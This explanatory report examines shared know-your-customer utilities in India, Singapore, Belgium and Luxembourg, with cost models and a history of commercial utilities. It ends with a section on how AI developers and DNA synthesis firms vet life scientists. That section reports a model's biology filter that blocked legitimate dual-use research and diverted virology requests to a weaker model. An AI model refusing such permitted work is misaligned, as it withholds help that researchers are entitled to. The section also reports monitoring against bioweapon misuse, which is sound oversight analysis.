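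The KRAs held 108.3 million records in April 2024, according to their press release in PersonalFN's *Is Your Mutual Fund KYC Status ‘On Hold’?*. They had validated 73% of the records, 15% had the lesser status of "registered", and 12%, or about 13 million, were on hold. Business Today (2024) reported that the mutual fund industry's association put the share on hold at 3%, but the association was counting fund accounts. One investor can have many accounts, and some people with KRA records own no funds.

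Neither figure measures fraud. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 108.3 million records belonged to someone using a false identity, and that the checks put all of those records on hold. They would account for about 10,800 of the 13 million on hold, or one in 1,200. Everyone else on hold would have had to update their details because of an invalid email address, an unlinked tax number or a missing document.

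SEBI relaxed the rules on 14 May 2024 after complaints from the market. Karvy KRA's *Review of Validation of KYC records under Risk Management Framework* (2024) set out how the agencies would sort records from 1 June:

| Status | What the KRA could confirm | What the investor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | Tax number, name, address, email and phone, and the link between the tax number and Aadhaar | Open an account with another firm without repeating KYC |
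| Registered | Tax number and name, and either email or phone, but not the address at its source or the link to Aadhaar | Continue with existing firms, but submit documents again to a new one |
| On hold | Neither email nor phone | Trade only after correcting the record |

Records moved from "on hold" to "registered" if either the email or the phone worked, or if the only problem was an unlinked tax number. The relaxation also ended a separate freeze. On 8 July 2023 NSDL, a depository that holds investors' shares in electronic form, had suspended the accounts of people who had not linked their tax numbers to Aadhaar. NSDL said in *SEBI Circular on review of validation of KYC records by KRAs* (2024) that it would lift those suspensions on 1 June 2024, nearly eleven months after they began.

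Some investors still could not trade. SEBI let people who were already clients on 31 March 2024 sell their holdings even if a KRA could not verify their details, but newer clients had less protection. From 31 August 2024, NSE, India's largest stock exchange, barred clients from trading if their records had reached a KRA in July and were on hold. These clients could not even close open positions, so someone with a losing futures contract might have had to hold it until it expired, even as the loss grew.

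An investor could also be unable to trade because a broker had not uploaded their records to a KRA, since only clients with "registered" or "validated" status could trade. In late 2025 some brokers had still not uploaded all their clients' records. Several brokers asked for more time, and NSE gave them until 30 January 2026.

### Why investors still repeated checks

The relaxed rules let more people trade, but many would still have to prove their identity again to a new firm. An investor with "registered" status could keep buying funds from her existing company, but a new one would ask for her documents. A temporary exemption let non-resident Indians with "registered" status use new firms until 30 April 2025.

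Brokers and fund companies also had to upload the same client's records to both a KRA and the central registry. SEBI's circular of 6 June, *Uploading of KYC information by KYC Registration Agencies (KRAs)* (2024), made the KRAs responsible for uploading to the central registry. From 1 August 2024, they had to send each verified record there within seven days, and they had six months to send their existing records. Two days before the start date, Karvy KRA told firms in *Upload of KYC information by KYC Registration Agencies (KRAs)* (2024) that the connection was unfinished and that they could keep uploading records themselves.

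In October 2025 the finance ministry issued a notification to put the link into operation, according to Simpliance's *Notification regarding opertaionalisation of key interoperability framework under PML Rule, 2005* (2025). The notification let firms use the central registry directly or through a KRA. Taxmann's *Govt. Allows SEBI Intermediaries to Access CKYCRR Directly or via KRAs* explains that an upload through a KRA counts as the firm's own, so the firm keeps its legal duties. In October 2026 the finance minister again called for simpler KYC, Business Standard reported. The link was still a priority at her ministry's December workshop, 28 months after the KRAs should have begun sending records.

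Under SEBI's instruction, records moved in only one direction. If the teacher had a record in the central registry from her savings bank and then wanted to buy shares, she would still need a record at a KRA, validated by that agency. The two systems apply different tests, so a record that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

SEBI's *Consultation paper for simplification of client on-boarding* later described other repetition within the securities market. The KRAs standardised identity and address details but not others, such as income and occupation, so clients gave those other details to every firm they approached. Firms also verified mobile numbers that were already linked to Aadhaar. A woman who had changed her name in both the tax and Aadhaar databases still had to show a marriage certificate or an official notice to update her KYC record.

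SEBI proposed that the KRAs store and share clients' income range, occupation, place of birth and status as a politically exposed person (someone who holds or has held a prominent public position). Sharing an income range would save some data entry, but SEBI accepted that the firm and the KRA might both be unable to verify it at its source. A client's incorrect answer could then reach several firms at once. SEBI wanted the KRAs to mark the details they had independently verified, so that firms could at least tell these from the client's own statements.

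Under the paper's plan, the KRAs would also review each record at least every five years and warn firms when an identity document had expired or a child had turned 18. If a client did not confirm her details in time, the KRA could make her record less portable. These measures would leave fewer outdated records, but some people would have to prove again facts that had not changed.

### Who controls a record

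Different parties may have the right to keep a KYC record, view it, correct it and charge for it, so asking who owns it can be misleading. Data protection law generally gives people rights over information about them without making it their property. An institution can own the computer that stores a file but have little control over what happens to the contents.

SEBI's rules for KRAs that close show how limited an operator's ownership of its records can be. A departing agency must hand all its records, including the history of changes, to another KRA so that investors do not have to start again, according to Outlook Business' *Sebi Issues New Rules to Surrender KRA Registration to Protect Investor Records*. A similar rule would have helped Invidem's customers if their banks still wanted the shared files when Invidem closed.

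Permission to view a record depends on both regulators and customers. Regulators decide which kinds of institution can use the system, and they can widen the group after people have handed over their data. For example, SEBI's *Enabling sharing of information by KYC Registration Agencies (KRAs)* (August 2026) addressed access for firms in India's international financial centre, which have a different regulator. Customers of the central registry approve individual downloads with a one-time code, which can prevent misuse. According to NSDL's copy of SEBI's guidance, a KRA notifies the client when a firm downloads or changes her record, which helps her spot misuse.

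A firm can also keep its access to a client's record after the client leaves. SEBI's consultation paper noted that no explicit rule required a broker to tell the KRA when a client closed her account. The KRA could therefore keep sending her new address and phone number to a firm she had left years earlier. SEBI proposed that the broker report the closure within three working days and that the KRA remove the link within two more.

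Institutions have a duty to correct records, but customers usually have to ask one of them to do it. An investor who gets no help can complain through SEBI's online system, which allows 21 days for a response. Other firms may continue to use the wrong details until the record is corrected.

The right to charge for records is a separate matter. CERSAI charges institutions to download records, even though other institutions collected and verified the information. A bank that pays the fee gets access to the record but does not own it.

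### Disputes over consent, masking and fees

In September 2023 CERSAI told institutions to obtain explicit consent before downloading a customer's record. It cited India's new Digital Personal Data Protection Act and said many account-opening forms had no consent clause. A clause in a long form is weak protection, since a customer may sign without reading it. CERSAI also could not easily tell whether an institution had obtained the signature. The one-time codes, introduced 19 months later, moved part of the check from the institution to the registry.

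In July 2025, CERSAI responded to complaints about unauthorised downloads and repeated updates, which it traced to technical faults at outside companies that connected institutions to the registry. *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars* does not name the complainants or the companies. The recorded outcome was a warning to institutions that they used such suppliers at their own risk and remained responsible for any lapse.

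Institutions resisted the masking of identity numbers mainly by asking for more time. CERSAI announced the change in October 2024 and planned to introduce it in mid-December. At the request of several institutions, it postponed the date to 20 January 2025, as Business Standard reported, and ruled out another extension. The institutions had to change their search and download systems, so the delay may have had more to do with software than with any objection to privacy.

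These episodes show friction between CERSAI and the institutions, but the notices record no formal proceedings over them. None of the 20 notices in the index concerns a dispute over fees or the commercial reuse of records. The unauthorised downloads come closest to commercial reuse, though CERSAI attributed them to a technical fault. A clearer case would be a lender using a downloaded record to advertise insurance when the customer had approved the download for a different purpose.

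### What data protection law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal basis and a specific purpose. They must collect only the data they need, keep it accurate and delete it when they no longer have a reason to hold it. The regulation protects people, not companies, so the tile maker's registered address could go into a shared file with few restrictions, while the founder's passport and home address would need more care.

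A bank can usually justify collecting a founder's passport because the law requires it to identify customers. A shared utility may have no such duty of its own, so it needs either to act on the bank's behalf or to find another legal basis. Consent is not always a good basis, because a founder who can get a loan only by agreeing to share her file may not be consenting freely.

The limit on purpose restricts what a utility can do with files it already holds. The law might let Invidem give a bank the founder's passport for a KYC check but not let it give the passport to the same bank's marketing department. The limit on quantity discourages very large standard files. A local bank offering a payroll account may not need the extra evidence that a trade bank requires, even if the utility would find it convenient to collect everything any member might want. One solution is to store files in separate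 sections and release only those a bank needs.

The regulation also lets a person see the data an organisation holds about her and have errors corrected. The organisation must then tell everyone it gave the data to about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To do so, a utility has to keep a list of recipients, much as CERSAI links institutions to a record. This gives the person a way to find out where the wrong information went, though it does not guarantee that every recipient will update its own copy.

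### Why shared suspicions are harder to contest

If a shared file contains the wrong birth date, a customer can correct it with a passport. A note that the customer's payments looked suspicious is much harder to challenge, because no document proves that someone is not laundering money, and the bank may be unable to explain its concern. Banks generally may not tell customers that they have reported a suspicion to the authorities, because a criminal could use the warning to move money or destroy evidence.

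Sharing also makes a mistaken suspicion more harmful. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are criminals. Its system flags 80 of the criminals, but also 999 innocent customers, or 1% of the rest. About 93% of the customers it flags are innocent. If the bank closes all the flagged accounts but keeps the flags to itself, the innocent customers can look for another bank. If it shares the flags with four other banks that act on them without question, the same people may lose access to all five.

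Flags can also appear to confirm each other. Suppose one bank flags the teacher because of an unusual transfer, and two others then flag her because they have seen the first bank's flag. A fourth bank that looks her up later finds three flags, although only one bank has seen anything unusual. The shared system could prevent this by recording where each flag came from. It could also remove the copies once the first bank no longer suspected her, but only if that bank reported the change.

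The project by four Swedish banks to flag customers in a common system would have had to deal with these problems. EU Regulation 2024/1624 will let banks form partnerships to exchange some information about higher-risk customers. A member must make its own assessment of information shared by another member before turning a customer away because of it.

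## What a shared utility costs and when it saves money

A utility saves banks work but has costs of its own. Whether the savings cover them depends heavily on how much checking each bank still does after it opens a shared file.

### A simple cost model

Suppose N customers each deal with an average of m institutions that use the utility. Without the utility, each institution spends c on collecting and verifying a customer's file, so together they spend Nmc. With it, each institution spends only r, the cost of the repeat work that the shared file doesn't replace. The utility spends u on each customer, plus fixed costs of F for such things as software and management. The total is then N(mr + u) + F, and sharing saves money when

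N[m(c − r) − u] > F

The institutions also have to assess each customer's risk. If each assessment costs a, they spend Nma on assessments with or without the utility, so this cost doesn't affect the comparison unless the shared file makes assessments quicker or slower.

The table uses invented numbers: 100,000 customers, 1.5 institutions per customer, c = 200, u = 150 and F = 5 million. All amounts are per year, with the cost of building the system spread over its expected life.

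| Cost in millions | r = 80 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions' checks without the utility | 30 | 30 |
| Repeat work that remains with the utility | 12 | 3 |
| Utility's work on the files | 15 | 15 |
| Utility's fixed costs | 5 | 5 |
| Total with the utility | 32 | 23 |
| Result | Loss of 2 | Saving of 7 |

Before fixed costs, the gain is 3 million in the first case and 12 million in the second. After fixed costs, the utility loses money in the first case and saves money in the second, because the banks use its files to replace more of their own checking. It breaks even when r is about 67, so banks must give up about two thirds of their own checking before they save anything.

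Adding customers helps only if the utility gains on each one. With r at 80, each customer contributes 30 towards the fixed costs, so the utility would need about 167,000 customers to break even. But if each customer dealt with only one member institution, the utility would lose 30 on every file, and adding customers would increase the loss.

The value of c should include only costs that a bank can avoid. Standard Chartered's *How to make onboarding new Customers simpler, faster and better* (2019) called the cost of a utility compared with in-house checks "a true stumbling block", especially for banks that had already invested in their own digital systems. Suppose such a bank's checks cost 200 on average, but 80 of that is for software it has already paid for. It can avoid at most 120 by joining. If every member were in this position, the gain before fixed costs would fall from 12 million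 to zero, even with r at 20.

The model also leaves out customers' time. If avoiding each set of forms is worth 40 to a customer, customers would save up to 2 million a year. That would cancel the loss in the first column, but the banks would receive none of it, so they could reasonably abandon a utility that caused no overall loss.

### Singapore's utility for corporate customers

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, spent 2017 and much of 2018 exploring a shared utility with local and foreign banks. At a conference in November 2018, its managing director, Ravi Menon, said the partners had paused the project because the utility would have cost more than it saved the banks (Menon 2018, *Singapore FinTech*). He said they had made good progress in harmonising the banks' KYC processes and connecting the proposed utility to their systems.

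In the model's terms, the left side of the inequality was smaller than F. MAS and the banks' association gave no figures for the separate terms in their public statements, but they indicated where some of the costs came from.

The fixed costs were high partly because the banks' systems differed so much. IBS Intelligence's *The rise of the KYC Utility* quotes the association's report on the project, which put integration at more than a third of the total cost. If integration made up a third of the 5 million in fixed costs in the example above, it would cost about 1.7 million. Even with free integration, a utility with r at 80 would lose about 300,000 a year.

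The design also covered too much. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project*, a Q&A on the report, says that it was expensive to bring different banks together and to seek one end-to-end solution for every kind of client. The association suggested starting smaller or dividing the market into segments. Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders’ “widely divergent” needs were a challenge for halted KYC project* reported that differences among the parties had lengthened and complicated the work. Such differences can raise both u and r, because each file costs more if the utility collects everything that any bank wants, and each bank has more left to do if the utility collects only what all of them want.

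The association also reported that the project had no viable business case "in a projected term", so the length of that term may have mattered. Suppose the 5 million in annual fixed costs is 25 million for construction, spread over five years. A utility that gains 12 million a year would recover the 25 million in just over two years. If the gain was 3 million a year for the first two years, while banks learned to trust the files, recovery would take more than three and a half years.

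Singapore had much more success with individuals. Its MyInfo service lets people share government-verified personal data with a bank. By the time of the speech, more than 20 financial institutions were using it for over 110 services, and Menon considered the personal KYC problem "substantially solved". The government had already collected the data for other purposes, so u was low, and banks had little reason to doubt the data, so r was probably low too. The corporate project also involved the government's data systems and the company register, but company files require much more information than a register contains.

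Some predictions of large savings came from people with a commercial interest. KPMG's *Could blockchain be the foundation of a viable KYC utility?* (2018) estimated that a prototype tested in Singapore in early 2017 could save 25–50%, and it invited readers to contact the consultancy about their KYC programmes. Such an estimate is hard to use without knowing whether it accounts for the utility's own costs. In the example, banks that halved the 30 million they spend on checks would save 15 million, but the utility's work on the files would use up all of that and leave nothing for the fixed costs.

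The IBS Intelligence article also came from an interested party. Its author, Wayne Johnson, ran Encompass, the software company that later supplied Invidem. Johnson blamed the Singapore project's failure mainly on the cost of integrating an inflexible design, and recommended highly configurable technology. Johnson saw no reason for the Nordic utility to fail if it kept to its main objective and a flexible design.

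### Commercial rivals

Companies had already tried to run KYC utilities as businesses. Besides Swift's registry, three of the best known served banks and their large clients, such as investment funds:

- Clarient was set up in 2014 by the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes securities trades in the United States, and six large banks, according to Finextra's *Thomson Reuters to buy Clarient and Avox* (2017).
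- KYC.com belonged to the data company Markit and the outsourcing company Genpact. Citi, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Morgan Stanley helped design it, FTF News reported.
- Org ID belonged to Thomson Reuters, which launched it in 2014.

Bloomberg joined them in May 2016 with a similar service called Entity Exchange.

Clarient was the first to lose its independence. Thomson Reuters agreed to buy it in February 2017, after DTCC and the founding banks approached the company, according to WatersTechnology's *Thomson Reuters Buys DTCC's Clarient and Avox Reference Data Arms*. A-Team Insight's *Big News at Thomson Reuters with Acquisitions of Avox and Clarient* reported a rumour that DTCC no longer wanted to fund Clarient. Thomson Reuters then combined Clarient with Org ID under the name KYC as a Service.

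In October 2017, Thomson Reuters (2017) said that the combined service had more than 50 financial institutions as clients and managed over 350,000 KYC records. These figures don't show how many institutions used each record. If most records had only one user, the service was acting as an outsourcing contractor and saved little through sharing.

Less than two years later, in June 2019, Refinitiv, which had taken over this part of Thomson Reuters, announced that it was withdrawing the service. A-Team Insight's *Refinitiv Withdraws KYC as a Service Solution* said that the service was believed to have too few users and high overheads, though Refinitiv did not confirm this. Refinitiv was a strong competitor in the wider market for KYC and anti-money-laundering products, where NeuGroup's *Bloomberg Exits KYC and the Market Moves On* (2019) put its share at more than a quarter. It kept its other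 products, including World-Check, a database for screening names. A screening database may be easier to run at a profit, because the company can sell the same entry to thousands of banks without asking the person concerned to fill in a form.

Bloomberg had confirmed its own exit that April. It gave no reason, but CTMfile's *KYC solutions market is horrendous* blamed insufficient demand. NeuGroup's sources said a change of management had led to a review of Bloomberg's products.

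KYC.com seems to have survived as part of a larger business. Markit became IHS Markit and then joined S&P Global. In December 2022, IHS Markit announced on a product page that KYC was now part of Onboarding Accelerator, a service built on an existing network with more than 12,000 customers. Swift's registry also grew out of an existing network. A company with an existing network can spread some of its fixed costs over other products, and its customers already have a reason to log in.

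### What rivalry costs customers

The rivals also made it harder for each other to succeed. Fenergo's *KYC Utilities: The Second Coming* (2019) argued that the early utilities had separate member banks, so few customers overlapped and members could reuse little information. Fenergo sells onboarding software and was promoting a decentralised alternative, but its argument follows from the model, because splitting the banks among several utilities lowers m at each one.

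If the tile maker's three banks each join a different utility, the company still has to file three times and may also have to learn three systems. With the earlier numbers and r at 20, each utility gains only 30 on its file, or 90 in total. A single utility would gain 390, because it would prepare one file and save 180 at each of the three banks. Three utilities also have three sets of fixed costs.

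Competition between utilities may still have some benefits, since a single utility could raise its prices or neglect its service. Ray (2015) reported in *Update on Utilities* that some firms preferred several utilities to a monopoly. A common standard like the Wolfsberg questionnaire reduces the duplicated work because a customer can copy the same answers into each system, but each utility still has to check them.

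Customers also lose the work they put into a utility when it closes. According to CTMfile, Coca-Cola's director of international treasury spent six months assembling a group of companies, including Citi, Merck, UPS, Cargill and Procter & Gamble, to use Bloomberg's service. That effort would have been worth much less once Bloomberg decided to leave, and other treasurers could reasonably decide to wait for a clear winner.

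### Joining first and sharing the bill

Banks had the same reason to wait, even though no utility could succeed if they all did. Ray found in 2015 that many were holding back until they knew how the utilities would affect their operations, whether the utilities would work together and which would win.

The earlier example shows why the first bank has the hardest decision. Suppose Bank A serves all 100,000 customers and Bank B serves half of them, which gives the average of 1.5 institutions per customer. With r at 20, each bank saves 180 per customer on its own checks. The utility costs 20 million a year, including fixed costs.

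| Millions per year | A joins alone | Both join and pay by use | Both join and pay equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saves on its own checks | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| A pays | 20 | 13.3 | 10 |
| A's result | Loss of 2 | Gain of 4.7 | Gain of 8 |
| B saves on its own checks | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B pays | 0 | 6.7 | 10 |
| B's result | Zero | Gain of 2.3 | Loss of 1 |

If A joins alone, it loses 2 million. B can then bargain for a low price, because any contribution would leave A better off. If B pays 3 million, B gains 6 million and A gains only 1 million. Each bank would therefore like the other to join first, even though they would gain 7 million together. They can avoid this problem by agreeing on the fees and joining on the same day, which is one advantage of a utility that several banks set up together.

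Splitting the cost equally is simple, but it suits banks of similar size. In the table, B would refuse an equal share. Charging for each use of a file matches what each bank pays more closely to what it saves. The fee must be at least about 133 per use to cover the utility's costs, and no bank will pay more than the 180 it saves. With r at 80, a bank saves only 120 per use, so no fee it would accept could cover the utility's costs.

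Customers usually pay nothing. KYC.com charged no fee to customers who submitted and shared their information, and i-Hub's *FAQ* says the Luxembourg platform is free for individuals and businesses. Charging them nothing makes sense even though they benefit, because a fee would discourage them from submitting the information banks need.

When one of the banks does the checking, it spends 200 on a new customer, and a second bank saves 180 by reusing the result. If the second bank paid the first 90, each would spend a net 110, and the first would have more reason to produce a file that others can use. A fee as small as India's 2016 download charge, about one rupee, would do little to reward a careful bank even if the bank received all of it.

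### Belgium's Kube

Belgium's Kube platform uses this bank-led design for companies. According to Belfius, the country's four major banks agreed to create it with Isabel Group, which connects businesses to their banks. A customer enters its details through the first bank, which verifies them to a standard shared by all members. Isabel Group says other members can then see the record and its verification status if the customer approves.

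Here the first bank still does a full check and only the later banks save money, so the gain per customer becomes (m − 1)(c − r) − u. But u is much smaller, since the utility only stores the record and passes it on. Suppose u is 10 per customer and everything else stays the same.

| Result after fixed costs | r = 80 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The utility checks each file | Loss of 2 million | Saving of 7 million |
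| The first bank checks each file | Zero | Saving of 3 million |

The bank-led design saves less when banks trust the files, but it loses less when they don't. It may be a safer way to start, especially if many customers have only one bank. With four large banks, each will probably be the first bank for some customers and a later one for others, so the burden may balance out without payments between them.

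Isabel launched Kube in October 2024 with 100,000 companies and expected more than 700,000 by the end of 2025 (Isabel, 2024). Isabel's later, undated page, *Know Your Customer, the Smarter Way*, gives a total of over 300,000 legal entities and still presents 700,000 as a target for 2025. Kube had grown quickly by then, but the page doesn't show whether it reached the target. Like the totals for India's registry, Kube's total doesn't show how many records a second bank has used.

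Kube's standard has 97 data fields, while Invidem's had more than 200. A shorter form is cheaper to complete and easier for banks to agree on, but it may leave each bank with more questions of its own to ask.

### Luxembourg's i-Hub

Luxembourg's i-Hub does more of the work centrally. According to the European Commission, the state-owned postal and telecommunications company POST Luxembourg founded it in 2016, and the bank BGL BNP Paribas later took joint control. Spuerkeess, BIL and Banque de Luxembourg also became shareholders in December 2022. i-Hub's chief executive, Pascal Morosini, said in corporatenews.lu's *Financial centre players pool their AML/KYC processes within I-HUB* (2022) that banks found anti-money-laundering and know-your-customer processes increasingly costly and time-consuming to maintain.

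i-Hub appears to be working, at least for ordinary bank customers. Spuerkeess' *Simplify your administrative processes with i-Hub!* tells them that they can update their details once and, if they consent, have the change reach every participating bank where they are a customer. But in an undated interview with Delano, Nasir Zubairi, who headed a public-private body that promotes financial technology in Luxembourg, said that no shared KYC system had yet been widely adopted there. The five shareholders were at different stages of introducing i-Hub, and investment funds and private banks had needs that it did not meet.

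The interviewer also noted that i-Hub was still making losses. This is a bad sign for the company, though its owners could still be saving money. Suppose, in the earlier example with r at 20, that the utility charged the banks 15 million a year for work that cost it 20 million. The utility would lose 5 million, while the banks would save 12 million after paying its fees. i-Hub's accounts would show only its own loss. The shareholders would have to measure their savings themselves, and their willingness to keep funding the company is only indirect evidence that they are satisfied.

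Zubairi thought the main obstacle was liability, which stays with the bank when i-Hub makes a mistake. Zubairi preferred that regulators recognise one central platform and let it take over the liability. This would probably lower r, but the platform would need insurance or capital to cover its mistakes, which would raise its costs.

### What compulsion changes

A government can solve the problem of who joins first by requiring everyone to join, as India did. It can also prevent banks from dividing among rival utilities. In the example, if compulsion raised the average number of member institutions per customer from 1.5 to 3, even a utility with r at 80 would save 16 million a year.

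But membership doesn't make a bank trust the files. If every bank joined and then repeated the entire check, r would be 200, and the country would spend 20 million a year on the utility without saving anything. India's requirement to reuse records only partly prevents this, because it has exceptions.

Mandatory membership can be particularly expensive for small institutions. If a local lender with 2,000 customers had to spend 100,000 a year on its connection to the utility, it would spend 50 per customer before any fees. If only a tenth of those customers had a usable record from another institution, it would spend 500 for each record it could reuse. The state could let such lenders use a simple website instead of connecting their systems, or require larger institutions to pay more of the fixed costs.

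Making a utility compulsory also removes a useful test of whether it is worth its cost. The banks in Singapore could stop when they saw that the savings were too small, and Clarient's owners could look for a buyer. Indian banks cannot leave the central registry, so their continued membership is not evidence of its value to them. The government could find out by asking a sample of institutions to record how long they spend on new customers with and without a shared file.

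## How AI and biological tool providers vet researchers today

AI developers, makers of biological design tools and DNA synthesis companies all vet some of the researchers who use their products. They mostly do so separately, and a researcher may have to apply more than once to the same company.

Suppose a virologist runs a laboratory at an American state university and is developing a vaccine for cattle. She wants an AI model to help her plan experiments, a biological design tool to suggest proteins for the vaccine, and a synthesis company to make the DNA for the ones she picks.

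### OpenAI

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research, to a limited group of business customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), the company reserved access for organisations that worked on improving human health, did legitimate research and had strong security and governance.

By November there were two tiers, which OpenAI calls Discovery and Research in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes a newer model. OpenAI decides which tier an applicant qualifies for, and an organisation needs another review to move up from Discovery. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, presumably because it has checked them less.

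The virologist's university has no enterprise agreement with OpenAI. As her lab's principal investigator (the scientist in charge), she can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which is open only to labs at US universities. Approval would cover only her lab, so a colleague in another lab would have to apply separately, even with an email address from the same university.

Companies and other institutions apply by a different route, through an employee authorised to represent them, who verifies the organisation, describes the research and submits the application. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, that person must also pass a government ID check, and a member of OpenAI's team reviews the submission. OpenAI looks for research with a clear public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. If OpenAI approves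 the application, an owner or administrator of the organisation's account accepts the terms and authorises activation.

OpenAI therefore checks the ID of whoever submits the form, but relies heavily on the organisation to choose suitable users. It expects the organisation to give access only to people with a defined need and to remove it promptly when that need ends. If a drug company gave access to a careless employee, OpenAI might find out only through its own monitoring or a report from the company.

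OpenAI has a separate application, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology. OpenAI asks for proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A veterinary school developing a cattle vaccine would show that fit more easily than a software company with the same project.

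After approval, the terms require the customer to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours and to tell OpenAI about any material change to its application. They set no date for the next review, unlike India's rules for bank customers' records, but OpenAI can ask for more documents throughout the access period and can suspend access at its discretion. If the virologist left her university and nobody told OpenAI, her approval could remain in effect.

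Several other OpenAI programmes overlap with these. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, and its criteria include biosafety and security controls. The Academic Plan does not include the API, which lets other software use the model. If the virologist wanted to build a tool for tracking outbreaks, she could apply for free API use under the *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. OpenAI would also provide launch support for such projects, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

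OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes another programme, for faculty members and postdoctoral researchers who have published in an eligible field in the past three years. OpenAI treats it as separate from the Academic Plan. The virologist could therefore have to tell OpenAI three times where she works.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is the general version, with safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, which suggests that many scientists would gain little by applying for Mythos. A virologist probably has more to gain, because Anthropic has restricted virology more than most fields.

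In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on an earlier version, Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the filter still generally blocked dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that could also help someone cause harm. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that requests about virology went to a less capable model instead. The same month, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was working with the US government on life scientists' access to Mythos models, and that the first participants had enrolled.

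Life scientists can now apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 describes the accepted users as vetted organisations, but it does not list the required documents or give a date for reviewing an approval. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It plans to offer an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and responses stored on the customer's own systems.

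A researcher who passes Anthropic's checks could still lose access to a model without having done anything wrong. Mythos 5 became unavailable earlier in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations after the government lifted export controls and approved their access.

Anthropic also checks scientists who want free or cheaper access. Its team plan requires a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit research institution, who can then add the rest of the lab. The virologist would qualify, but the plan would not give her access to Mythos. She could also apply for research credits worth up to $50,000 per project, and Anthropic would assess whether her proposed work could accelerate harmful applications.

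Anthropic's May 2025 report on protections against chemical and biological weapons listed access controls among the company's safeguards. Events in September 2026 showed why these controls need to cover more than identity. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The physician Gounder (2026) counted five cases in *Anthropic report*. A passport and a university contract can establish that someone is a scientist, but they reveal very little about the person's intentions.

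Google's best-known controlled release in biology is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Google DeepMind published the code in November 2024 but provides the trained model only on request, for non-commercial use, and decides for itself whom to accept. These conditions protect Google's commercial interests at least as much as they protect against misuse. Google may also have a vetting programme for life scientists who use its general Gemini models, but this is unconfirmed.

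### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is usually a model trained on DNA, protein or other biological data. The virologist might use one to find a version of a viral protein that stays stable in a vaccine.

Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, offers several such models on one platform. People who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences fill in a short form, the *Request for Research Access*, and review may take up to 30 days. The restriction applies only to certain subjects, so a researcher who studies plant enzymes may never need the form. The virologist might not discover that she needs it until she has started work, and then have to wait up to a month.

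Developers of downloadable models have less control after approval than companies that run models on their own computers, which can monitor each request and withdraw access. If the virologist downloads a model to her university's computers, the developer usually cannot see what she does with it or make her copy stop working, so the check before the download matters much more. Swift has a similar problem once a correspondent bank has downloaded a file.

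*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which Carter wrote for NTI, proposes a common approach to deciding who gets access. NTI is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework responds to the concern that some tools could make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, although many have beneficial uses.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows more directly from banking. It sets out three tiers of protection for biological AI tools. The developer first establishes who the researcher is and which institution is accountable for her, then screens the tool's outputs and looks for suspicious patterns of use. The paper combines them because an identity check alone would miss gradual misuse, while monitoring anonymous users would not reveal who was responsible.

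The proposal would rely on checks that universities already make when they hire and train researchers and review their work for biosafety and ethics. This would spare the virologist another background check. But her university hired her mainly for her scientific ability, and its biosafety committee reviews particular laboratory experiments. Neither process was designed for deciding whether she should have an unrestricted AI model, and the committee may never see work she does only on a computer.

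### DNA synthesis companies

When a researcher opens an account with a DNA synthesis company, the company typically asks for her name, institution, contact details and delivery address, and screens them against sanctions lists. It then compares each sequence she orders with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins.

Most orders raise no concern. If one does, an employee asks what the DNA is for and whether the virologist has a legitimate reason to want it. The company may ask for her publications, evidence of her university's biosafety approval or the name of a biosafety officer who can confirm it. It can then fill the order, refuse it or contact the authorities.

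A gene synthesis company does not have to repeat every customer check for every order, but it does have to screen each new sequence. If it approves a customer's order for a vaccine protein in March, it still has to screen a different gene that the customer orders in June. Screening an order resembles monitoring a bank payment because both examine what an established customer is doing now.

Many of the largest companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. Its members agree to follow a common protocol for screening sequences and customers and to keep records for at least eight years. No law requires a company to join. Under the protocol, each member makes its own checks, so the virologist cannot use one member's approval to skip the questions at another.

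### What the law requires of synthesis companies

American companies must already obey sanctions and export controls, and special rules govern the possession and transfer of certain dangerous pathogens, toxins and genetic material. But these laws cover particular people, countries and materials, and do not generally require companies to vet everyone who buys synthetic DNA.

The United States has tried to fill the gap through research funding. Under a framework that the White House science office published in 2024, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that attested to screening their orders and customers. A supplier with no federally funded customers would have had much less reason to comply.

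An executive order of 5 May 2025 required the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version, leaving universities unsure what they would have to require of suppliers. In September 2026, Gounder still described gaps in DNA screening and said there were "no legal guardrails" against some potentially dangerous uses of AI in biology.

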